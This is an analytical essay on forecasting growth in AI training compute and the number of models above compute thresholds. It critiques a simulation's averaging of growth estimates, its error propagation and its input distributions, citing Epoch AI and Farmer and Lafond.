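Growth in new capacity is easy to confuse with growth in the total stock. The two rates converge if sales grow at a constant rate, but when sales growth slows, the stock's growth rate takes time to fall to the new level. Suppose yearly sales are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units, so that their growth slows from 6x to 2.5x. The stock is then 1, 7, 22 and 59.5 units, and it grows by 3.1x in the third year and 2.7x in the fourth. This is roughly what happened after the surge of 2023, and it suggests that growth in the world's stock will keep falling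 towards 2.5x unless sales growth picks up again. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Large developers have increased their compute faster than the world's stock has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, if their compute grew 4x a year and the world's grew 3x, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip supply. The gap between 4x and 3x is therefore temporary, and a forecaster who extends a developer's growth rate past 2030 assumes that chip production will speed up a great deal. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that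 Anthropic's spending on compute was growing by 4x a year and OpenAI's by 3x.

The growth rate of 5x for training runs is based on limited recent data. Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, but noted in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated, with extremely wide uncertainty, that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Recent chip sales are better documented, because chip makers report revenue, but they are two steps away from model counts.

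Kumar and Manning's simulation uses growth in the compute available for AI work, part of which they then assign to training released models. None of the five rates measures exactly this. The growth rate of the world's stock, about 3x, is closest to their definition. OpenAI's 4x is more relevant in practice, because chips used to recommend videos don't add to the count of large models.

### Asking experts

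A third source is expert elicitation, in which a forecaster asks people who know the field for their probabilities. Usually each expert separately gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for a precisely defined quantity, such as the factor by which the largest training run will grow over the next three years. The forecaster fits a distribution to each expert's percentiles and then combines the distributions.

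Experts can account for things that have not yet shown up in the data. They may know about delays at a construction site, a contract for power, or a company's plan to spend its compute on research instead of larger training runs. They can also estimate the probability that the trend will break, which a fitted line can't provide.

Experts' answers aren't independent of the other sources. An expert who has read that training compute grows by 4x to 5x a year will probably start from there, so ten experts who agree on 4.5x may add little to the original trend. Their record on related questions is also mixed. AI Futures Project reports that respondents to AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 expected the best score on a coding benchmark to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.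 Revenue pays for compute, so an expert who made that mistake might well have underestimated compute growth too.

A forecast for the next year or two should rely mostly on past data, because most of the chips and buildings involved are already on order. Further ahead, a forecast built from its parts becomes more valuable because limits on training time, wafers and market share start to matter. Experts are most useful for judging how likely those limits are to constrain growth, and less useful for supplying another central estimate.

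### Averaging rival estimates or mixing them

Kumar and Manning trusted the 3.4x estimate more because a detailed analysis lay behind it, and gave it three times the weight of the historical 6.3x. The weighted average is

$$0.75 \times 3.4 + 0.25 \times 6.3 \approx 4.1.$$

Adding random noise from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a 90% interval of about 3.3x to 4.9x for the growth rate.

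This range excludes one of the two estimates used to build it and barely includes the other. The historical rate of 6.3x is more than four standard deviations above the centre, so the simulation would draw a rate that high less than once in 100,000 tries, even though Kumar and Manning gave that estimate a quarter of the weight. The 3.4x estimate, which has the other three quarters, is near the lower end, with only about 8% of draws below it.

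The 6.3x and 3.4x estimates describe different quantities in different periods, and their sources disagree about whether the rapid growth of 2017 to 2023 can continue. Averaging makes sense for noisy measurements of the same quantity, but here it produces a rate that neither source supports. Kumar and Manning's noise of 0.5, for which they give no derivation, doesn't reflect how far apart the estimates are. It produces an interval about as wide as Epoch AI's for a single fitted trend, 3.6x to 4.9x.

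The alternative is to mix the estimates. In each run, the simulation picks 3.4x with a probability of three quarters or 6.3x with a probability of one quarter, and keeps that rate for the whole period. The difference is large after four years:

| Method | Growth rate | Compute after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing, three runs in four | 3.4x | 134-fold |
| Mixing, one run in four | 6.3x | 1,575-fold |
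| Averaging, before noise | 4.1x | about 290-fold |

From the mixture, an official would learn that there is a one-in-four chance of more than thousandfold growth, which the average leaves out. Changing the weights in the average wouldn't restore that possibility, because it would move the centre of the range but not change its width, which is set by the noise. Kumar and Manning call their weighting subjective and publish results for three other weightings.

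A mixture of two exact rates rules out growth of 4x or 5x, the rates Epoch AI has measured for OpenAI's compute and for frontier training runs. Giving each estimate its own noise helps. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mixture has a median of 3.6x and a 90% interval of 2.6x to 6.7x. That is about two and a half times as wide as the interval from averaging, and the extra width comes entirely from the disagreement between the sources. The mixture still has a dip between its two peaks, which is hard to justify if growth could slow gradually from one rate to the other.

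For a forecast like this one, a single broad distribution would be better. A lognormal with a median of 4x and a 90% interval of about 2.5x to 6.5x covers the rate of new chip sales at the bottom and the historical growth in total training compute near the top. It gives about a 23% chance of growth above 5x, close to the 25% weight Kumar and Manning gave the faster estimate, and about a 28% chance of growth below 3.4x. The exact bounds are a judgement, and another forecaster might reasonably choose 2x or 7x. The forecaster should be able to say which rival estimates fall inside the bounds and why any others don't.

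## How uncertainty about growth widens the interval each year

A range of 4x to 6x a year looks narrow, but a forecast applies the growth rate again for every year of the horizon. If compute starts at $C(0)$ and multiplies by $g$ each year, then after $T$ years

$$C(T) = C(0)\,g^T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dC}{C} = T\,\frac{dg}{g}.$$

A small percentage change in $g$ therefore changes $C(T)$ by about $T$ times that percentage. Raising $g$ by 1%, from 5x to 5.05x, adds about 4% to compute after four years and about 10% after ten. Larger increases have a more than proportional effect. Raising $g$ by 20%, from 5x to 6x, slightly more than doubles compute after four years.

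If the growth rate is the only uncertain input, the ratio between the top and bottom of the interval is

$$\frac{C_{\text{high}}(T)}{C_{\text{low}}(T)} = \left(\frac{g_{\text{high}}}{g_{\text{low}}}\right)^T.$$

The table uses 4x to 6x, which is Epoch AI's 90% interval for frontier language models.

| Horizon | Growth at 4x a year | Growth at 6x a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4-fold | 6-fold | 1.5 |
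| 2 years | 16-fold | 36-fold | 2.3 |
| 4 years | 256-fold | 1,296-fold | 5.1 |
| 10 years | 1.0 million-fold | 60 million-fold | 58 |

Doubling the horizon squares the ratio of the interval's upper bound to its lower bound. To keep the ten-year ratio no larger than the four-year ratio in the table, a forecaster would have to narrow the range of annual growth rates to between about 4.5x and 5.3x.

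### Four sources of error

A forecaster can misjudge the starting level as well as the growth rate. Growth may also be unusually fast or slow in individual years, and the trend may break.

An error in the starting level changes the forecast by the same ratio at every horizon. If compute today is a third of what the forecaster believes, the forecast for every later year is three times too high. Errors this large happen. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of undisclosed training runs, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26. Nesov lowered that guess in a reply to backslashN (2026), in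 the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, but noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, so the disclosure is better evidence of how many models exceed that threshold than of how much compute the largest ones used.

A starting value that is too high causes a larger forecast error if the forecaster also used it to estimate growth. Suppose someone calculates growth from the first and last points of a five-year record, and the last point is three times the true value. The estimated annual growth factor is then about 25% too high, and a four-year forecast overshoots by a factor of about 7.

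A yearly shock raises or lowers growth in one year without affecting growth in later years. Over $T$ years, these shocks partly cancel, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to $T$, while the typical size of the sum grows only with the square root of $T$.

Some shortfalls reverse. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI focused on post-training (the further training after the main run), which it could not yet scale to the same size. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* similarly describes a "pause, not a halt", which it attributes to the time it takes to build data centres and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. If developers later return to the old trend line, the dip was scatter around the trend, and its variance belongs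 with that of the starting level. The dip was a yearly shock if growth instead resumes at the old rate from a lower level, because compute then stays below the old trend line in every later year.

A persistent error in the growth rate pushes every year in the same direction. Nothing cancels, so the error in $\log C(T)$ is proportional to $T$ and its variance to $T^2$. If these errors are independent of one another, their variances add:

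$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\log_{10} C(T)\right] = \sigma_0^2 + \sigma_s^2\,T + \sigma_g^2\,T^2$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the starting level, $\sigma_s$ of a single year's shock, and $\sigma_g$ of the growth rate, all in orders of magnitude. The formula does not account for a break in the trend, whose effect depends on when it happens.

Suppose the starting level is within a factor of 1.5 of the truth nine times in ten, each yearly shock is also within a factor of 1.5 nine times in ten, and the 90% interval for growth is 4x to 6x. The middle columns show each source's share of the variance.

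| Horizon | Starting level | Yearly shocks | Growth rate | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44% | 44% | 11% | 3.4 |
| 4 years | 11% | 44% | 44% | 11 |
| 10 years | 3% | 28% | 69% | 130 |

Better estimates of today's models would noticeably improve the one-year forecast but barely affect the ten-year one. At four years, the interval is more than twice as wide as the growth rate alone would make it.

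### When the rate comes from a few years of data

If a forecaster estimates the growth rate from past data, yearly shocks affect the forecast twice. Future shocks will move compute off the trend, and past shocks have already distorted the estimate of the trend. An average over $m$ yearly changes has a variance of $\sigma_s^2/m$, which takes the place of $\sigma_g^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\log_{10} C(T)\right] = \sigma_0^2 + \sigma_s^2\left(T + \frac{T^2}{m}\right)$$

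The two terms in the brackets are equal when $T = m$. Beyond that horizon, error in the estimated rate contributes more than all future shocks combined.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives the bracketed part of this formula for the costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. Forecasters usually have to estimate the size of the shocks from the same short record, so the paper multiplies the expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated shock variance, by $(m-1)/(m-3)$ and replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, which has fatter tails.

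Kumar and Manning used seven years of data, 2017 to 2023, which give only six yearly changes. Suppose those changes had a standard deviation of 0.15 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.4. If the forecaster knew the true average growth rate and the true standard deviation, the four-year 90% interval would run from the median divided by 3.1 to the median multiplied by 3.1. If the forecaster had to estimate both from the six changes, that factor would be 6.0.

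Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from each past year with enough data, using the previous five yearly changes, and compared the 6,391 forecasts with actual costs. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. To match them, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that a fast year tends to be followed by another, with a correlation of about 0.45 between neighbouring years.

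The 53 technologies don't include training compute, which may behave differently from a cost because developers can increase it by spending more. Compute could also be harder to forecast, since the technologies that improved fastest had the largest yearly shocks, and training compute has grown faster than any of their costs fell.

### Drawing the growth rate once or every year

A simulation has to treat uncertainty about growth as either persistent or yearly. Kumar and Manning give growth a mean of 4.1x and a standard deviation of 0.5. The program can draw one rate at the start of each run and keep it to the end, or draw a new rate for every year. The two versions can differ only in the position of one line of code.

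The 5th and 95th percentiles of the annual growth rate are 3.28x and 4.92x. If the program draws the rate once and uses it every year, compute grows 115-fold over four years at the lower bound and 587-fold at the upper bound, a difference of a factor of about 5. If it draws a new rate each year, the bounds are about 180-fold and 405-fold, a difference of a factor of a little over 2.2. A simulated path then grows faster than 4.92x in all four years only if it draws from the top 5% four times in a row, which happens on average once in 160,000 runs. The difference between the two methods increases with the horizon. After ten years, the bounds differ by a factor of 58 with a single draw and 3.6 with a new draw each year.

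Kumar and Manning write that the noise accounts for uncertainty in "the actual annual growth rate". This could describe either method, so a reader who wants to reproduce their compute projection can't tell which of the two intervals to expect. The difference matters less for their headline result, because model counts are less sensitive to it than compute is.

Past data can help a forecaster choose between the methods, but only to a limited extent. If growth is unrelated from year to year, growth over four-year periods should have twice the standard deviation of yearly growth, on the logarithmic scale. If the rate is constant within each four-year period but differs between periods, the standard deviation should be four times as large. Six yearly changes are far too few to tell these cases apart. More data of the same kind still wouldn't show a forecaster's uncertainty about a constant growth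 rate, because a constant rate produces no variation in the record.

Evidence for a persistent error must then come partly from elsewhere. One sign is that good sources disagree about the long-run rate, as Kumar and Manning's two sources do with 3.4x and 6.3x. If the lower figure is right for 2026, it is probably closer for 2027 as well. Another sign is that supply expands slowly. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a shortage of capacity can hold back growth for more than one year. Growth in chip sales also dropped after 2023 and then stayed at the lower rate.

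Drawing a separate growth rate for each year would suit errors with short-lived causes, such as a delayed chip or a large release that slips from December to January. It would be the better choice if past growth had varied randomly from year to year around an undisputed average.

Most of the uncertainty in compute projections is about the average growth rate, so drawing the rate once per run is more realistic than drawing a new one each year. A simulation can also do both, by drawing a long-run rate once per run and adding a new shock each year. Correlated yearly shocks give a wider interval than independent yearly draws but a narrower one than a single draw. If the spread of growth in any one year is the same as before, but neighbouring years have the correlation of 0.45 that Farmer and Lafond needed, the upper bound after four years is about 2.9 times the lower bound.

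The choice matters even more when the growth range is wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty. With the broader distribution suggested earlier, 2.5x to 6.5x a year, the four-year bounds differ by a factor of 46 if the rate persists and by a factor of less than 7 if the program redraws it each year. Someone could widen the growth range and then lose most of the extra width by putting the draw inside the yearly loop.

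### Slowdowns make the interval lopsided

The variance formula treats high and low errors as equally likely. A possible slowdown does not fit that pattern. If growth falls by $\delta$ orders of magnitude a year at date $B$, then $\log_{10} C(T)$ ends up lower by

$$\delta \times \max(0,\,T-B).$$

The loss is zero until the break and grows every year after it.

Suppose compute grows 4x to 6x a year, with a median of 4.9x, and the rate is drawn only once. If that rate holds for four years, median growth is 576-fold. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the rate halves, with the slowdown equally likely to come after one, two or three years. Starting from the median rate, compute would then grow 72-fold, 144-fold or 288-fold, respectively, over the four years.

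| Four-year growth | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break possible | 256-fold | 576-fold | 1,296-fold |
| 30% chance of a slowdown | 67-fold | about 450-fold | about 1,190-fold |

Allowing for a possible slowdown reduces the lower bound by almost three quarters but the upper bound by only 8%. The median is now almost seven times the lower bound, while the upper bound is 2.6 times the median. A forecaster who allowed for the slowdown by widening the interval equally in both directions would set the upper bound far too high.

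Several possible breaks in compute growth have at least rough dates. One is the end of growth in training time, which Epoch AI puts around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. To get the interval, Epoch AI repeatedly sampled a trend for training time and a value for the longest worthwhile run (6 to 14 months), then calculated when training time would reach that limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a one-year limit instead and gives a date around 2029, with an interval of 2026 to 2036.

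Suppose training time, which has been growing 1.4x a year, stops growing and nothing makes up for it. Compute at the end of 2030 would then be lower than on the unbroken trend by a factor of about 6 if the growth stops in August 2025, 3.4 if it stops in May 2027, and 1.6 if it stops in September 2029. The 2030 forecast therefore varies almost fourfold depending on which of these dates is right.

Limits on money and chip supply could also slow compute growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects OpenAI's compute from the company's own spending forecasts, and growth in that projection slows from about 2028. Growth could slow as the leading companies reach the limit on their share of the world's chips, unless total chip production speeds up. Epoch AI argues that such a speedup would require dramatic economic changes, because AI capital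 spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Developers might also slow down on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. A limit on pretraining loss would not directly limit compute, since that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. It could still delay the largest pretraining runs and then let several go ahead at once, so that compute would appear to stay flat and then jump.

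A forecaster should also include the possibility that growth speeds up, but for compute, most of the breaks with known causes and approximate dates would slow growth. Farmer and Lafond's results also slightly favor slower progress. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than they forecast, though they had less data at those horizons.

A forecaster who doesn't expect a particular break in growth can use a model in which the growth rate drifts. Economists use such models for forecasts over decades, and *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* describes one by Müller and Watson in which the average moves over time.

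 That 2020 paper presents the moving average as a way to capture breaks that arrive at random. If the growth rate takes a random step with standard deviation $\omega$ every year, the steps add

$$\omega^2\,\frac{T(T+1)(2T+1)}{6}$$

to the variance of $\log_{10} C(T)$. Over long horizons this grows roughly with the cube of $T$, faster than any term in the earlier formula. Farmer and Lafond found no sign of such rapid growth in their errors. For training compute, whose growth rate has visibly changed more than once, a small drift seems a reasonable addition to any forecast longer than about five years.

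### Converting between levels and dates

Forecasters can also ask when compute will pass a given level. With steady growth, compute reaches a level $L$ after

$$T_L = \frac{\log_{10}\left(L/C(0)\right)}{\log_{10} g}$$

years. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so 10^28 is a factor of 20 away. Counting from that run, the frontier gets there in 2.2 years at 4x a year and in 1.7 years at 6x. The two dates are only six months apart. For 10^30 FLOP they are 15 months apart, which still sounds fairly precise for a forecast about five years ahead. But the same two growth rates, applied to the same horizon, give levels of compute that differ by a factor of about 7.

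The date looks more certain only because compute grows fast enough to cover a large factor in little time. A factor $f$ in the level is equivalent to $\log_{10} f / \log_{10} g$ years, where $\log_{10} g$ is the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year.

| Difference in level | Time at 5x a year | Time at 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 months | 9 months |
| 5-fold | 12 months | 21 months |
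| 10-fold | 17 months | 30 months |

A threefold error in the starting level, for example, shifts every date by about eight months if growth is 5x a year.

Converting a gap in compute into a delay requires the growth rate around the date in question, so a slowdown makes dates much less certain. In the example above, compute reaches 576 times its starting level in four years if growth stays at 4.9x per year. If growth halves to 2.45x after two years, compute is four times lower by then, and reaching the same level takes another year and a half.

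Whitfill and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts of what AI can do. They model the length of software tasks that AI systems complete half the time, and assume that this length grows in proportion to compute on a logarithmic scale. In their projection, the slowdown in OpenAI's compute delays month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. For month-long tasks completed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. The 2029 and 2033 dates come from trends up to 2025 and are now out of date, but any slowdown delays more distant milestones by longer, because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate.

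Since the record for the largest training run can't fall, the chance that it passes a level by some date equals the chance that it is above that level on that date. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. If a forecaster's median for the largest run by then is 2 × 10^27 FLOP, with a lognormal 90% interval that extends a factor of 3 either way, their answer should be about 85%.

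Repeating this calculation for a series of dates gives the distribution of the crossing date. The 5th percentile is the first date on which the chance of having crossed reaches 5%, and the 95th percentile is the first on which it reaches 95%. If the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that growth stops before the frontier gets to 10^28 FLOP, the chance of having crossed never reaches 95%. The 90% interval for the date then has no upper end, even though the interval for compute in any given year is still finite.

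## Simulating model counts from uncertain inputs

The number of other models that will exceed a threshold depends on how developers divide the compute they don't use for the largest training run, so a forecast of that run alone can't predict it. Kumar and Manning built a simulation that turns each year's compute into a list of models of different sizes. The growth rate is only one of the simulation's inputs.

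### One run, step by step

For each year from 2025 to 2028, a run goes through these steps:

1. The program projects the compute available for AI work, using a growth rate that averages 4.1x a year.
2. It assigns a fixed share of that compute to training models that developers will release. The share is 40% at first and 30% later. Call the resulting amount $C$.
3. It takes a largest-model share, $s$, drawn from a lognormal distribution between 0.05 and 0.50. The year's largest model uses $sC$.
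4. It divides $C$ among models of different sizes by the rule $A(m) = m^k$. Here $m$ is a model's compute as a fraction of the largest model's, and $A(m)$ is the fraction of $C$ that goes to models of that size or smaller. The program draws $k$ from a uniform distribution between 0.9 and 1.1.
5. It splits the range of sizes into bands. Within each band it samples models of random size until they have used up the band's compute.
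6. It counts the models above each threshold and adds them to the total from earlier years.

The median and 90% interval for each threshold and date come from 1,000 such runs.

Under the allocation rule in the fourth step, if $k$ is 1, models up to a hundredth of the largest model's size together get a hundredth of the compute, models up to a tenth of its size get a tenth, and larger models get the other 90%. The larger models' share is 87% if $k$ is 0.9 and 92% if $k$ is 1.1, so in every run most of the compute goes to a fairly small number of large models.

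In a simulation run with 2 × 10^27 FLOP for training in 2025, a largest-model share of 0.16 and $k = 1$, the largest model uses 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The band from 3.2 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP has a budget of 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. If the program draws sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average model in this band uses about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, so the budget is enough for about 14 models. The band below has a tenth of the budget and models a tenth of the size, so it also contains about 14 models.

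Because the sizes are random, two runs with identical inputs give slightly different counts. In this example, the number of models in a band would typically vary by two or three. That variation matters for a threshold that only a handful of models exceed, but it hardly matters for a total of 165.

Epoch AI's simulation first projects the largest training run from investment, the price-performance of chips and the length of the run. It then takes the number of notable models in each year as an input and draws each model's training compute from the historical distribution. The total compute of all models is a result of these draws. Kumar and Manning's model instead takes the total as an input and calculates the number of models, without limiting that number to what existing developers could plausibly release.

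### The forecast counts

These are Kumar and Manning's main results for fixed thresholds, as running totals of released models:

| Training compute above | By the end of | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2026 | 24 | 12 to 38 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2027 | 47 | 27 to 81 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 2028 | 3 | 0 to 8 |

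For 10^27 FLOP, the median is two models by the end of 2026. The median number of new models within one order of magnitude of the year's largest is 14 to 16 in every year.

Kumar and Manning describe the growth in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP as faster than linear but slower than exponential. Going by the medians, developers add about 23 models in 2027 and 34 in 2028, but the total grows 1.96-fold in 2027 and only 1.72-fold in 2028. Compute grows about fourfold each year over the same period. Epoch AI's median scenario follows the same pattern, with about 10 such models at the start of 2026, 30 a year later, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The total triples in the first year, but grows by only about 1.7x a year from 2028 to 2030.

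### A formula for the count

With $k = 1$, a short calculation gives nearly the same medians as the simulation and shows where the pattern comes from. The top band, from a tenth of the largest model's size up to the largest, has $0.9C$ to spend. As a first guess at the size of a typical model in it, take the geometric mean of the band's two ends, $sC/\sqrt{10}$, or about $0.316\,sC$. The number of models in the band is then

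$$\frac{0.9\,C}{0.316\,sC} \approx \frac{2.85}{s}.$$

Each lower band has a tenth of the compute of the band above it and models a tenth as large, so it holds the same number. The number of bands between a threshold $T$ and the largest model is $\log_{10}(sC/T)$, which gives a yearly count of

$$N \approx \frac{2.85}{s}\,\log_{10}\frac{sC}{T}.$$

In a toy example of the same kind, Kumar and Manning get about 56 models per band when the largest model takes 5% of the compute, and 5 models when it takes 50%. The formula gives 57 and 5.7.

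The geometric mean is slightly too small, however. If sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the few largest models in a band pull the average up to $0.39\,sC$. The allocation rule gives this result directly. Models with sizes between $m$ and $m + dm$ receive $C\,dm$ of compute and use $sCm$ each, so

$$N = \int_{T/(sC)}^{1} \frac{C\,dm}{sC\,m} = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{sC}{T} = \frac{2.30}{s}\,\log_{10}\frac{sC}{T}.$$

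This is about a fifth lower than the first version. With the median share of about 0.16, it gives between 14 and 15 models in the top band, in line with the published medians of 14 to 16. The first version gives 18. The better constant is 2.30, though 2.85 is good enough for a rough check.

Here are both versions for a year with 10^28 FLOP of training compute and a threshold of 10^26:

| Largest-model share | Largest model | Models, using 2.85 | Models, using 2.30 |
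|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 40 | 32 |
| 0.16 | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 21 | 17 |
| 0.50 | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 10 | 8 |

The formula can also reproduce the forecast over several years. It needs a value for $C$, which can be worked out from the published median of three models above 10^28 FLOP in 2028. With a share of 0.158, that median implies a largest model of about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP and a total of 10^29. Going backwards at 4.1x a year, and assuming that the share of compute for training falls from 40% to 30% in 2027, $C$ comes to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025. About 25 models already exceeded 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. The running totals are then:

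| Training compute above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 47 | 78 | 115 | 162 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 79 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 28 |

The simulation's medians were 24, 47 and 81 models for 10^26 FLOP, 165 for 10^25 FLOP in 2028, and two for 10^27 FLOP in 2026. A single fitted number is therefore enough to get within three models of all five medians. Readers can check the central forecast or redo it with other inputs on a calculator, but they still need the simulation for the intervals.

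The formula is less reliable far below the frontier, because there the exponent $k$ matters more. For other values of $k$, the count becomes

$$N = \frac{k}{s}\cdot\frac{1-x^{\,k-1}}{k-1}, \qquad x = \frac{T}{sC}.$$

In the top band, this gives $2.3/s$ models whether $k$ is 0.9, 1 or 1.1. In the third band down, it gives $3.7/s$ if $k$ is 0.9 and $1.4/s$ if $k$ is 1.1. By 2028, 10^25 FLOP is more than three orders of magnitude below the largest model, and the number of new models above it that year is 62 if $k$ is 0.9, 47 if $k$ is 1 and 36 if $k$ is 1.1.

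### Why growth matters less than concentration

Once the largest model is above the threshold, the number of new models above it each year grows with the logarithm of that year's training compute. Doubling the compute adds $\ln 2 / s$ models, or about four with the median share, whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. If compute grows by a constant factor $g$ each year, the yearly count rises linearly, by $\ln g / s$ models a year, or about nine at 4.1x. The running total then grows roughly with the square of time.

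The number of models near the frontier doesn't depend on total compute. If the threshold is always a tenth of the largest model, $sC/T$ is always 10 and the count is $2.30/s$. The published medians stay between 14 and 16 because the distribution of $s$ is the same in every year. Regulators shouldn't treat this stability as a finding about the industry, because it follows from the assumption that concentration won't change.

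Epoch AI's projection can be used to test this relation because it doesn't use the same allocation rule. In its median scenario, the total compute of all models is about five times that of the largest run, a share of 0.2. For that share, the formula predicts 11 to 12 models within a factor of ten of the largest. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 in 2030, a figure extrapolated from past counts. Its conservative scenario has 3 and its aggressive one 56, which under the formula would correspond to shares of 0.77 and 0.04. Both shares are outside the range of 0.05 to 0.50 that Kumar and Manning considered.

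For thresholds far below the frontier, the model count is almost inversely proportional to the largest model's share of compute. In the example with 10^28 FLOP, cutting that share from 0.50 to 0.05 quadruples the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The increase is less than tenfold because the largest model is also ten times smaller, which puts it closer to the threshold.

Near the frontier, the effect reverses because compute that is spread too thinly produces fewer very large models. The count rises as the share falls only while the largest model is more than $e$ (about 2.7) times the threshold. With the same 10^28 FLOP and a threshold of 10^27, the formula gives three models at a share of 0.50, four at 0.27, three at 0.16 and none at 0.05.

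The simulation runs with the most models above 10^25 FLOP mostly have a low largest-model share, and these runs tend to have few models above 10^28. With a share of 0.06, the formula gives more than 300 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and none above 10^28. An official who plans for the upper end of both intervals, 306 models above 10^25 and 8 above 10^28, is therefore using a combination that the simulation would rarely produce. A forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing a few complete runs along with the percentiles.

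### The shape of an input

Bounds alone don't fix an input's distribution, as the largest-model share has already shown, and there is often no neutral choice. A forecaster who knows only that the share lies between 0.05 and 0.50 might treat every value in that range as equally likely. Someone else might treat every value of its logarithm as equally likely, or every value of $1/s$, which is the number of models as large as the year's largest that the total compute would pay for. All three are "flat" distributions with the same bounds:

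| Evenly spread quantity | Median share | Models in the top band |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 0.275 | 8 |
| $\log s$ | 0.158 | 15 |
| $1/s$ | 0.091 | 25 |

The median count varies threefold even though the bounds stay the same. Kumar and Manning's lognormal has the same median as the second row, but its values cluster around the middle instead of being evenly spread. Epoch AI found a similar effect when it changed the distribution of model sizes. Its original distribution combined data from 2010 to 2024, and using data from a single unusual year instead, such as 2010 or 2017, changed the counts by up to a factor of two.

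A forecaster should choose the distribution's shape by checking the model counts it implies. Here, the forecaster would ask whether 8, 15 or 25 models a year near the frontier seems most realistic, and how surprising 40 would be. These questions are easier to answer than whether a share is lognormal, because people who follow the industry can list recent models and count them.

A lognormal variable can take any value above zero, so "between 0.05 and 0.50" could mean either that the program discards values outside the bounds or that the bounds are percentiles and some draws fall beyond them. The difference mainly affects the top of the interval, because low shares produce the high counts.

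### Inputs held fixed

A fixed input adds nothing to the width of the interval, however doubtful it is. The clearest example in Kumar and Manning's simulation is the share of compute that goes to training released models. They took the 40% and 30% figures from Dean's forecast. Dean estimates that OpenAI used about 40% of its compute for training runs in 2024. He expects a leading company to stay at 40% through 2026 and then fall from 30% to 20% during 2027, as experiments and synthetic data generation take up more of its chips. Dean calls that part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast", and it describes one leading company, while Kumar and Manning apply it to AI work as a whole.

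Later evidence suggests that the share is lower. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. These companies also use compute to serve customers, so the share of all their compute must be lower still. However, research uses chips less efficiently than a large training run does, so final runs account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the money spent.

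How much this matters depends on how the simulation sets its starting level. Working back from the fitted 2 × 10^27 FLOP at 4.1x a year gives about 1.2 × 10^26 for 2023. The largest recorded model that year used 5 × 10^25, so this is a plausible total for all the recorded models, and the simulation's totals seem to be anchored to recorded training runs. If they are, a share that is too high by the same factor every year cancels out, and only changes in the share would affect the forecast. A fall from 40% to 30% would lower each later year's count by about two models, and a fall to 20% by between four and five.

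If the total isn't anchored in this way, an error in the share has the same effect as an error in compute. A true share of 10% instead of 40% would mean a quarter of the training compute and about nine fewer models above 10^25 FLOP each year, or 35 fewer by the end of 2028. The lower bound of 103 is low enough to cover a shortfall of that size from the median, but only because other inputs are uncertain. The simulation never combines a 10% share with high concentration.

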